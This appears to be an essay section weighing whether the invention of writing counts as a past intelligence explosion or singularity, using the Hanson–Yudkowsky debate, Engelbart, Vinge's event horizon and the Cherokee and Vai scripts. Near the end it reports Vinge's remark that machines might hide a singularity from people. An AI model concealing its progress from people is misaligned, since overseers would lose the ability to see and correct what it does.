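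The loop would be strong if the engineers were programs running on the chips they designed. The first doubling in speed would take 18 months. The engineers would then think twice as fast, so the next would take nine months, and the one after that four and a half. At this rate, infinitely many doublings would fit within 36 months, although physical limits would intervene first. Yudkowsky didn't expect this to happen, and used the example only to show how much changes when the engineers speed up along with their chips.

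Printing raised book production fortyfold, which was fairly close to a windfall. If a shortage of books had been the main obstacle to better ways of making them, the next big improvement should have followed quickly. But in the 1790s most printers still used a wooden hand press similar to Gutenberg's, and *The Times* of London began printing by steam only in 1814. Books may well have helped engineers develop the steam engine, so printing probably did contribute to its own improvement, but this took more than three and a half centuries.

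### Writing's own loop

Writing helped people improve writing and the tools that depend on it. Officials in Mesopotamia had scribes trained to keep accounts. Trainees copied lists of signs and worked through exercises, and over the centuries their teachers developed far more mathematics than bookkeeping required.

One result was a base-60 notation in which a sign's value depended on its position. Scribes were using it by about 2000 BCE, along with tables of reciprocals that turned division into multiplication. To divide 7 by 5, a scribe looked up 5 and found 12, because a fifth of 60 is 12. He then multiplied 7 by 12 to get 84 sixtieths, which is 1 and 24 sixtieths, or 1.4. The notation did not mark absolute size, so the same line of the table also worked for dividing by 300 or by a twelfth. The new notation made an existing kind of record, the table, much more useful. An intelligence explosion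 needs this sort of feedback, but here the feedback sped up calculation, and it isn't obvious that faster calculation helped anyone invent the next notation.

A few dated steps give a rough idea of the pace.

| Step | Approximate date | Years since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-cuneiform accounts | 3300 BCE | |
| Connected texts | 2600 BCE | 700 |
| Place-value numbers in base 60 | 2000 BCE | 600 |
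| Euclid's *Elements*, a textbook of proofs | 300 BCE | 1,700 |
| Brahmagupta's rules for calculating with zero | 628 CE | 930 |
| Gutenberg's press | 1450 | 820 |
| François Viète's algebra, with letters for known and unknown quantities | 1591 | 140 |
| The first scientific journals | 1665 | 75 |

The five gaps between improvements before Gutenberg average about 950 years and don't get steadily shorter. The gaps become short only after printing. If writing had started a runaway process in which each round of improvement took a few generations, improvements should have been coming much faster by Euclid's time than when the first scribes were working.

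Like other such lists, this one has faults, including a bias towards recent events. Adding the alphabet at 1800 BCE and the Greek vowels at 800 BCE would split the longest gap into gaps of 200, 1,000 and 500 years. The average gap before Gutenberg would fall to about 680 years, but the gaps still wouldn't shrink steadily.

The steps also don't form a single causal chain. Euclid's proofs didn't depend on Mesopotamian numerals, and Brahmagupta worked in India, within a different mathematical tradition. In Mesopotamia, mathematical tablets are plentiful from around 1800 BCE and then scarce for more than a thousand years. Some of that gap may reflect which tablets survived, but it is also consistent with a loop with k below 1, in which a burst of improvements triggers a few more and then stops.

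Hanson would expect most loops to end like this. In his opening posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he says that one tool "aids" another if people use the first when improving the second, and that these relations often form circles. Sometimes a group of tools enters a "storm" of mutual improvement. These storms usually run out quickly, and he counts no more than three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

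After printing, the feedback became much faster in places. In 1614 John Napier, a Scottish landowner, published the first tables of logarithms, which let people multiply large numbers by adding smaller ones. Johannes Kepler, working in Austria, read about them, computed his own, and used them to prepare the planetary tables he published in 1627. A new written tool had helped to produce another, better one within 13 years. Handwritten copies of Napier's tables could also have reached Kepler, but copying thousands of digits by hand would have introduced many errors.

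The number of scientific papers then doubled every 15 years, which is fast enough to look like a loop with k above 1 but doesn't show that earlier papers caused the growth. The number of scientists was also growing, and in the formula for a steady supply of ideas, this raises S rather than k. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, found that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips improved at a steady pace because companies kept hiring more researchers.

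Even if science did run away for a time, the runaway began more than four thousand years after the first connected texts. Writing had existed all that time without producing one, so dating the runaway to the invention of writing is hard to justify.

### What counts as the improved mind?

Yudkowsky thinks that human knowledge as a whole has fed on itself with a k above 1, but he denies that this has been an intelligence explosion. He divides the process of invention into levels. Natural selection built the brain, and the brain's basic workings let people acquire knowledge. Some of this is knowledge about how to find things out, such as scientific method, and people use the rest to make things. Over the past ten thousand years, progress in knowledge and in the things people make has repeatedly led to more of both, but it has hardly changed the brain's basic workings. He stresses that people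 couldn't use the gains from farming, science or computers to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. An AI that could rewrite its own code wouldn't have this limit, so he expects it to improve much faster.

Learning to read changes the brain's connections, but Yudkowsky's claim was about the rules by which brains learn. He made this distinction when a reader of his blog pointed out that brains rewire themselves throughout life. A Sumerian scribe's visual system adjusted to cuneiform by the same rules that let other people's brains adjust to tracking animals. His children inherited neither the adjustment nor an improved ability to make it.

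Hanson asked why anyone should reserve the word "recursive" for changes to mental architecture. He argued that many important innovations widened the range of things people could deliberately improve, and that each addition to that range made it easier to improve everything else. Writing fits this description well, because people can correct a law, a proof or a recipe line by line once it is on a tablet. Hanson added that such innovations could in principle speed up growth but had very rarely done so.

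Part of their disagreement was about the word itself. Hanson pointed out in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion* that "recursive" could mean growth that accelerates, or a circle of causes that each encourage the next, and that some such circles don't accelerate. Yudkowsky meant neither. He meant replacing one kind of equation with another:

y = F(t) becomes dy/dt = F(y)

In the first equation, progress y depends only on the elapsed time t, because something outside the process drives it at its own pace. In the second, the speed of progress is a function F of the progress already made. If F is a simple multiple, steady growth becomes exponential growth. If F is exponential, y becomes infinite in a finite time. If F levels off, so does the speed of progress, and Yudkowsky expected most self-improving AI systems to get stuck this way.

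Eurisko, an AI program that Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, shows that a feedback loop can reach a system's inner workings and still fade. It could revise its own rules of thumb, including the rules it used to revise rules. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reports that Eurisko and a related program seemed to work well at first and then stalled. Yudkowsky considered Eurisko's loop more tightly closed than anything in human culture, but its k was evidently below 1. On his account, human knowledge has a k above 1, but the brain stays the same. Whether gains reach the mind's inner workings is therefore a separate question from whether they run away, and a past intelligence explosion in Yudkowsky's sense would have to meet both conditions.

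### Engelbart and the brick

Douglas Engelbart, the engineer best known for inventing the computer mouse, came closer than most people to deliberately building a loop in which gains feed further gains. He wanted to give a team computer tools that would help it design better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

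Hanson used Engelbart as a test case in the debate. He argued that if tools that improve tools could let a small group get far ahead of everyone else, Engelbart's team should have done so, since Engelbart understood the possibilities years before others did. Yet the tools didn't make his team extraordinarily productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson's explanation is that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

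Yudkowsky's explanation is that the mouse was not recursive enough. Suppose Engelbart expected better editing to make writers 20 per cent more productive, but had overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter. The real gain would have been 2 per cent, because most of the work of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments, which an editing program doesn't help with. Only part of that 2 per cent would help people design better tools and so lead to further gains.

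Clay tablets relieve a scribe of remembering quantities and names, so their effect on invention depends on how much of the work of inventing is remembering. Remembering is a large share of the work in long calculations, but it may be a very small share of thinking up an alphabet. Many historians suspect that the alphabet's inventors were not trained scribes.

In his 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart took a broader view of what his tools were improving and divided the history of thought into four stages. People first learned to handle concepts, then to represent them with symbols. A shepherd who can count has to remember only the number 27, instead of what each of 27 sheep looks like. Next, people moved some of the symbols from their heads onto sand or paper. Engelbart expected the fourth stage to be computers that rearranged symbols automatically.

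To find out how much the third stage depends on its tools, he tied a pencil to a brick and timed how long it took to write a seven-word sentence.

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Typewriter | 7 seconds |
| Ordinary handwriting | 20 seconds |
| Pencil tied to a brick, large letters | 42 seconds |
| Pencil tied to a brick, normal size | 65 seconds |

With a brick attached to the pencil, handwriting of normal size took more than three times as long. Engelbart thought that if a civilization had only had pencils like this, its records, and therefore its commerce and government, would have developed differently. He also thought the effort of writing out long arguments would have discouraged people from experimenting with new ideas.

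That is plausible, but the demonstration measured only how fast someone could copy a sentence. Nobody tested whether people with bricks had fewer or worse ideas, so the rest is conjecture. History also gives some reason for caution, because Mesopotamian scribes produced advanced mathematics and long works of literature while writing on lumps of damp clay, which were heavy and dried out.

A year later, Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, described how a better writing tool might lead to further gains. He imagined a typewriter with a pen-like reader that could copy any passage from an old draft into a new one. Writers could then put down thoughts in any order and sort them later. This would let them handle more complicated arguments and keep files of reusable notes, which would make still more elaborate methods practical. Engelbart believed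 that human tools for thinking had always developed through chains like this. He explained convincingly how one gain leads to another, but he didn't estimate how large the later gains are compared with the first, which is what k measures.

### A person plus a pencil

Engelbart stated that his tools would not raise anyone's native intelligence. He thought the whole system of a trained person with language, tools and methods would become more intelligent. He called this intelligence amplification, a term he credited to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, and wrote that in this sense "the development of 'artificial intelligence' has been going on for centuries."

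Vinge took up the same term three decades later. He wrote that every improvement in people's ability to find information and pass it on is "in some sense" an increase over natural intelligence. His example is a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation, who even in 1993 could probably have got top marks on any written intelligence test. By that standard, a scribe with an archive also exceeded natural intelligence. But Vinge saw these gains as steps towards a future singularity, so the remark doesn't commit him to a past one.

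Hall says in his Foresight Institute essay that greater-than-human intelligence is easy to produce, because a person with a pencil and paper can multiply ten-digit numbers, which hardly anyone can do without them. He thinks people have made themselves more intelligent this way throughout history, with each gain contributing to the next. He expects this feedback to produce exponential growth, not a sudden leap to infinity.

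In his 2007 paper, Hall argues that individuals don't improve themselves without limit. They learn quickly as children and then level off, their memories are limited, and they die. The scientific community has none of these limits, and he sees no upper bound on what it might eventually learn. Although he doesn't say so, the community escapes the limits of its members' memories and lifespans largely through written records. This is a good argument for the importance of writing, but it supports a slow feedback loop rather than an explosion. Hall concludes that even human-level AI would need a community of researchers before its self-improvement could continue without limit, so any take-off would be slower than people often imagine.

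Some philosophers and psychologists reject Yudkowsky's distinction between the mind and its tools. In their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*, Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in his notebook, while a woman named Inga recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so its contents are among his beliefs even before he looks.

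If "The Extended Mind" is right, improving a notebook can improve its owner's mind. But the paper doesn't count every record as part of a mind. Otto, its example, always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it without question. A merchant's pocket accounts might meet these conditions, but a tablet in a palace storeroom, which an official had to find and a scribe had to read out, would not. Most early records at Uruk were more like the tablet.

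The psychologist Merlin Donald makes a historical version of the argument in *Origins of the Modern Mind* (1991). He thinks human thought went through three major changes. The first two, a capacity for deliberate imitation and then spoken language, required changes in the brain. The third was what he calls external symbolic storage, in which people keep memories in pictures, writing and other lasting symbols. Memories in the brain fade and are lost when their owner dies, but people can copy, rearrange and compare external ones. Donald considers this a change in the structure of the mind as real as the first two, even though it wasn't biological.

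Donald's argument is the most direct challenge to the claim that culture never altered the mind's architecture. It gives less support to the idea of a sudden break, because he traces external storage back to images people made tens of thousands of years before writing. It also leaves open how much each improvement in storage contributed to the next.

Science-fiction writer Ted Chiang accepts part of each side's case in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a 2021 essay for The New Yorker. He doubts that a single mind, human or artificial, can keep making itself more intelligent, and like Yudkowsky he uses a compiler to show how such a process can stop producing gains. But he thinks human civilization improves itself in this way. People ten thousand years ago could learn as well as people today, but they lacked the cognitive tools that later generations built up, such as numerals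 that make multiplication easy. Many people contributed to these tools over a very long time, and Chiang expects future progress to come from large numbers of people too.

Chiang's description fits the dated steps better than an explosion does. Writing improved minds in the relevant sense only if a mind includes its written records, as in the example of Otto's notebook. Anyone who accepts that still has to explain why the improved minds took about 950 years, on average, to reach each further step on the list.

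### Measuring a loop today

Researchers who look for such a loop in AI have much better data. One common measure is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text it hasn't seen. Under the usual scaling rules, each further drop in loss takes a larger increase in model size and data, so progress on this measure should slow unless developers keep adding much more of both.

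A lasting speed-up could mean that AI systems are helping to build better ones, but more computing power, more researchers or one very good idea could also bend the curve. A single idea would raise the level once without continuing to compound, like the $500 bond. To estimate k, researchers would need to know how much of each improvement came from the work of earlier models, and whether that contribution produced further improvements of similar size. They could adapt Yudkowsky's test by giving similar research teams older or newer models and comparing how quickly the teams make progress.

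Nobody has even a growth curve for writing, because there is no yearly measure of how well people in Mesopotamia could record and retrieve information. Researchers also can't run an experiment in which half the scribes of 2000 BCE use an older script.

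## Could people from before writing understand the world after it?

The event horizon school, which follows Vinge, judges an invention by whether people from before it could understand the world after it, not by whether the invention sped up growth or was self-reinforcing. In a 2012 interview with Wired, Vinge said that if Mark Twain, who died in 1910, turned up today, someone could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but that nobody could ever explain it to a goldfish.

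Vinge used similar comparisons for years. In a talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), he said events beyond the singularity would be as unimaginable to people "as opera is to a flatworm". In a 2008 interview, published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he said a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon.

Vinge didn't think any earlier invention had produced a gap in understanding like this. In 2003 he told Blaschke, in *Vernor Vinge*, that creating minds smarter than people is "qualitatively different from other technical advances". In a 1998 debate on his ideas, he predicted forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Writing is one of those past advances, so his comparison assumes it was easier to understand. A fair test has to set that assumption aside and look at whether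 people without writing could understand what it made possible.

Vinge sometimes put his claim more strongly. In *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995), he said that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity. Hanson objected during the 1998 debate that a goldfish fails to understand people because it can't think abstractly at all. He argued that people can, so a more capable mind should be able to explain a good deal to them. Hanson later wrote in the email thread *Singularity* that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" wasn't meant literally. He found "qualitatively less understandable" hard to object to, but that phrase makes the criterion a matter of degree. The Twain example suggests measuring that degree by how long an explanation takes.

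### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

"Unpredictable" can mean at least three things when people describe the event horizon, as they often do, as the point where prediction fails. An event is *unforeseen* if nobody predicted it, and *unforeseeable* if nobody could have predicted it from what people knew at the time. It is *unintelligible* if people could not understand it even after a patient explanation. Vinge's example of Twain is about intelligibility. Twain didn't predict smartphones, and perhaps nobody in 1910 could have, but he could have learned what they do.

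| | Next year's share prices | Today's world, for Mark Twain | Human life, for a goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen? | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |
| Unforeseeable? | Largely | In most details | Yes |
| Unintelligible once explained? | No | No | Yes |

The computer scientist Nick Szabo argued that if a singularity is a point past which people cannot predict, as the looser meanings have it, then the stock market is a constant singularity, and so is most of the weather. The comparison is a little unfair, since forecasters know that July will be warmer than January and that share prices rarely halve in a day. Still, failed forecasts are too common to mark a break in history.

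Szabo also asked how many people in the 1440s had imagined a society where most people could read. He thought unexpected changes of this kind had been happening for a very long time and didn't consider them singularities in any meaningful sense.

Requiring a singularity to have been unforeseeable is a stricter criterion, but it still includes too many discoveries. Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the content of a future discovery, because anyone who could would already have made it. By his argument, every important discovery was unforeseeable in some respect, including many that nobody would call a singularity.

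Vinge seems to have made a similar distinction about printing. According to the blogger tychoish, in *the dark singularity*, Vinge said in a magazine interview that people before Gutenberg could have conceived of a printing press, since they already had books, but could not have imagined its effects. On this second-hand account, printing was never unintelligible, although its consequences were unforeseeable.

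Vinge did not always separate being unable to predict a world from being unable to understand it. In io9's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens, it will be very obvious*, he predicted a world in which physical reality is as volatile as financial markets. Volatility makes a world hard to forecast, but a trader who loses money in a crash can usually understand an explanation of what happened.

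### Sequoyah and the talking leaves

No one can interview people from 4000 BCE, before writing existed, so the nearest substitute is the testimony of people who grew up without it and encountered it as adults. The best known of them is Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith born in the 1770s in what is now Tennessee, who spoke Cherokee and could not read any language.

Samuel Knapp, a writer who interviewed Sequoyah through interpreters in 1828, reported that the idea for a Cherokee writing system began with an argument. Sequoyah and his companions had seen white people get messages from paper, which they called "talking leaves". Most of the others thought the Great Spirit had given white people this power. Sequoyah insisted that people had invented it and that he could do the same.

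Sequoyah started work on a writing system for Cherokee in about 1809. At first he made a sign for every word, but he soon had more signs than anyone could remember. He then noticed that Cherokee words are built from a fairly small set of syllables, and gave each syllable its own sign. He borrowed some shapes from an English spelling book without knowing what sounds they stood for, so a sign that looks like a D stands for "a". By about 1821 he had 86 signs, which printers later reduced to 85.

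Other Cherokees were suspicious, so Sequoyah gave demonstrations with his young daughter, who had learned the signs. Someone dictated a message to one of them while the other was out of earshot, and the other then read it aloud. The Cherokee council voted Sequoyah a medal in 1824. In 1826 a missionary journal reported that young Cherokees were travelling long distances for lessons and could begin writing letters after three days. The *Cherokee Phoenix*, a newspaper in Cherokee and English, began publishing in 1828.

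A federal census in 1835 recorded readers of Cherokee in about half of households, so the claim in some popular accounts that almost the whole nation could read within a few years is probably an exaggeration. Reaching half of households in fourteen years, mostly without schools, is still remarkable. Three days is also close to the time that Vinge allowed for Mark Twain.

### A dream in Liberia

The Vai script, whose readers Scribner and Cole tested in the 1970s, began in a similar way. Its main inventor, Momolu Duwalu Bukele, told his story to the German missionary and linguist Sigismund Koelle in 1849. Bukele said that about fifteen years earlier, a tall white man had appeared to him in a dream and shown him how to write Vai words. When he woke he could not remember all the signs, so he and some friends made up new ones.

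Bukele's other explanation is more relevant to Vinge's criterion. As a young man he carried letters for traders on the coast. He was astonished when his master learned from a letter about something Bukele had done in a distant place, and he decided that the Vai should also have a way to speak to one another from far away. He had worked out what a letter does by watching its effects.

Bukele and his friends won the support of a local king and opened a school with benches and wooden writing boards in Jondu. Boys, girls and adults attended for about eighteen months, until a war destroyed the town. The script survived because people kept teaching it to one another. Koelle heard that in one town nearly all the men could read it to some extent.

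Neither case is a pure test. A missionary had taught Bukele to read a little English when he was a boy. The historians Konrad Tuchscherer and P. E. H. Hair have suggested that he knew about the Cherokee syllabary, because a Cherokee emigrant named Austin Curtis had married into a prominent Vai family. They found no proof of a direct link, but the two scripts may not be independent examples.

Both men had also lived near people who could read, so they didn't have to imagine writing from nothing. Their stories therefore can't show that anyone at Uruk could have foreseen what writing would lead to. They are better evidence about whether people could understand the later world, because Vinge also allows Mark Twain a guide to the new world.

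People with much less contact could also see part of what writing was for. In 1938 the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss gave paper and pencils to a band of Nambikwara, in western Brazil, who had no writing. Most of them drew wavy lines and lost interest. Their chief filled a sheet with similar lines and, during an exchange of gifts, pretended to read from it who should receive what. Lévi-Strauss concluded that the chief had understood how writing could increase his authority without understanding how it worked. This is the interpretation of one observer who barely spoke the language, but it is hard to see why else the chief would have pretended to read.

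### What a letter leaves out

Learning to read a letter is far from understanding everything people have built on writing. Someone who counts writing as a singularity could argue that Sequoyah and Bukele understood the tool, but that Vinge's criterion concerns the world the tool creates, including its sciences and governments.

Some of the world after writing is easy to explain aloud, such as Euclid's proof that the prime numbers never run out. If you multiply together all the primes on any list and add 1, none of them divides the result exactly, so the list must be missing at least one prime. With 2, 3 and 5, the result is 31, which is itself a new prime. A patient teacher could explain this to someone who had never seen a written number, although they might first have to spend some days on multiplication and division.

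Other products of literate societies are far too long to explain this way. The original proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a branch of algebra, fills more than 10,000 pages in hundreds of articles. Nobody could follow it by listening, so a person who never used writing could not understand its details. The same is true of a national tax code. This is the best reason to think that writing created something that people who lived before it could not have understood.

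People from before writing would struggle to understand the world after it because of limits in memory and training, which they could overcome by learning to read. A goldfish could never be taught to read, but somebody born in 4000 BCE had essentially the same kind of brain as somebody born today. An adult from that time would need much longer than Mark Twain to understand the modern world, perhaps many years, and might never become a mathematician, but most people who grow up with books don't either.

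In Vinge's novel *The Children of the Sky*, a stranded librarian uses records of how civilisations recover from collapse to take a medieval society towards spaceflight. Vinge told io9 that her plan skips whole stages of technological history. The novel suggests he thought a medieval society could learn modern technology if taught well, though it isn't evidence that this would work.

### Arguing about writing

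People could also discuss how writing was affecting them. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, written in about 370 BCE, Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth presents his inventions to King Thamus. Theuth promises that letters will improve people's memory and make them wiser. Thamus replies that an inventor is not the best judge of his own invention. He expects learners to stop exercising their memories and rely on written marks instead, and to seem wise after reading a lot without being taught. Socrates adds that a written text can't answer questions or defend itself when its author is absent.

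These are sensible arguments, and people still make versions of them about newer technologies. Thamus predicts a specific harm and gives a reason for it. But Plato, one of the most accomplished Greek writers, wrote the scene with hindsight, after Greeks had been using the alphabet for about four centuries. The dialogue shows that literate people could understand some effects of writing, but not that people without writing could have predicted them.

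The much older Sumerian poem *Enmerkar and the Lord of Aratta* has the same limitation. In it, a king of Uruk has a message too long for his messenger to repeat, so he presses the words into clay. The poem says that nobody had put words on clay before. The surviving copies date from around 1800 BCE, about fifteen centuries after the first tablets, and the poet seems to have got the motive wrong, since the earliest tablets are accounts rather than messages. Still, by then Mesopotamians saw writing as an invention that separated one era from another.

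### Would anyone notice?

Kelly would expect a story like this to appear only long afterwards. In an essay on his blog, The Technium, he argues that people inside a transition can't perceive it, because they would need the new level of organisation to do so. He imagines cavemen round a fire 100,000 years ago. One announces that they are talking, and the others have no idea what he means. The scene is absurd because people who were acquiring language gradually had no moment at which to notice it. The investor Esther Dyson suggested to Kelly that waking up is similar, since people understand the change only when they look back.

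The comparison suits language better than it suits the Cherokee syllabary. Sequoyah knew what he was trying to invent, his neighbours argued about it, and the council honoured him within a few years. Kelly could reply that they noticed a new tool but missed the new level of organisation that would grow from it, and that the Cherokee already had literate neighbours to compare themselves with. His view is quite plausible for Uruk, where there was nobody to copy and seven centuries passed between the first accounting records and connected texts, so each generation could notice only a small part of the change.

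Vinge accepted part of this view. He told Orban that the event horizon may be "a moot point" if people become smarter on the way to it. He recalled that at a 1982 conference the roboticist Hans Moravec agreed with everything Vinge said except the word "singularity". Moravec, who said he intended to "ride that curve", thought the transition would be smooth and intelligible to someone taking part in it.

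Vinge's metaphor comes from black holes. Someone outside a black hole never receives a signal from beyond the event horizon, but according to general relativity, someone who falls into a large enough one would notice nothing special while crossing the horizon. Vinge's claim is about the observer who stays outside, and Kelly and Moravec describe the one who falls in, so all three can be right about the same event.

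This complicates the use of Sequoyah as evidence. He came to understand writing by becoming literate, so he may have been part of the change and no longer an outsider to it. But he had grasped that marks can stand for speech before he had a working script. And if a few days of lessons are enough to make someone an insider, Mark Twain would also stop being an outsider after his day or two of explanations. Vinge's contrast between Twain and a goldfish makes sense only if learning from ordinary teaching doesn't count as becoming a different kind of mind.

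### Testing a break that shows only in hindsight

A criterion can be testable even if people can apply it only in hindsight. The committee that dates American recessions announced in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. It could date the recession because it examines measures such as employment and income, which could have led it to a different answer. Writing should be an easier case than any current technology, since historians have had five thousand years of hindsight.

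Kelly's version is difficult to test because he doesn't say what hindsight should reveal. He says the rules of the game change, but not which rules changed with writing. One candidate is the rule that information disappeared when the last person who remembered it died. Tallies and clay tokens had already broken that rule for quantities, so the date of the change would depend on the kind of information.

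His forecast for the next hundred years has a similar problem. He expects life to look ordinary while the real change builds, and he says any acceleration will only hide that change. Either an ordinary century or a hectic one would therefore fit his forecast.

In his 1998 contribution to the *Singularity* thread, Vinge listed possible scenarios and put a singularity that is "not recognizable" in the same category as no singularity at all. He also recalled an audience member at the 1982 conference who thought a gentle version, in which people and their machines gradually merge into a larger organism, had happened centuries ago. Vinge had come to find that version more plausible as a future path, but he didn't say whether he agreed that it had already happened.

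He was firmer in an interview with Marshall, in *time will tell*. He expected the singularity to be "strikingly evident", probably with physical effects and breakthroughs that no ordinary person understood. If claims of an invisible singularity became more common over the years, he would suspect that enthusiasts were defending themselves because nothing had happened. He allowed that a singularity produced by AI alone might be harder to perceive, especially if the machines wanted to hide it. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he also said that people might argue about exactly when a slow transition began and ended.

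For early writing at Uruk, the equivalent of Vinge's signs would be a result that nobody outside the scribes' offices could understand. An official's total for a year's barley doesn't qualify, because a scribe could read it out and a farmer who had delivered some of the grain could dispute it.

### Altman's gentle singularity

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, combined Vinge's vocabulary with a description close to Kelly's in *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post from June 2025. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote. He also noted that robots were not yet walking the streets and that people still died of disease. He expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes, because new wonders soon become routine. In his view, progress is one smooth curve that looks vertical when people look ahead and flat when they look back.

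His post is easier to test than Kelly's essay because it includes dated forecasts. He expected 2026 to bring AI systems that could work out new insights, and that year's mathematical proofs support this forecast. But a correct forecast is hard to reconcile with the claim that the event horizon has already passed. Someone beyond Vinge's horizon whose intelligence had not been amplified should struggle to understand events, let alone predict them a year ahead.

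Vinge told Marshall that if the singularity came through amplified human minds, one sign might be that a person woke up one morning with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that seemed as obvious as balancing a cheque book had a few weeks earlier. The machine-verified proof that Franzen reported in VentureBeat doesn't meet that standard, because a computer can check a proof without making it obvious to anyone.

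Altman also wrote that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would look at what many people do today and say they have fake jobs. Most farmers of that time could not read. The imagined farmer still understands enough about modern work to have an opinion, though he may be wrong.
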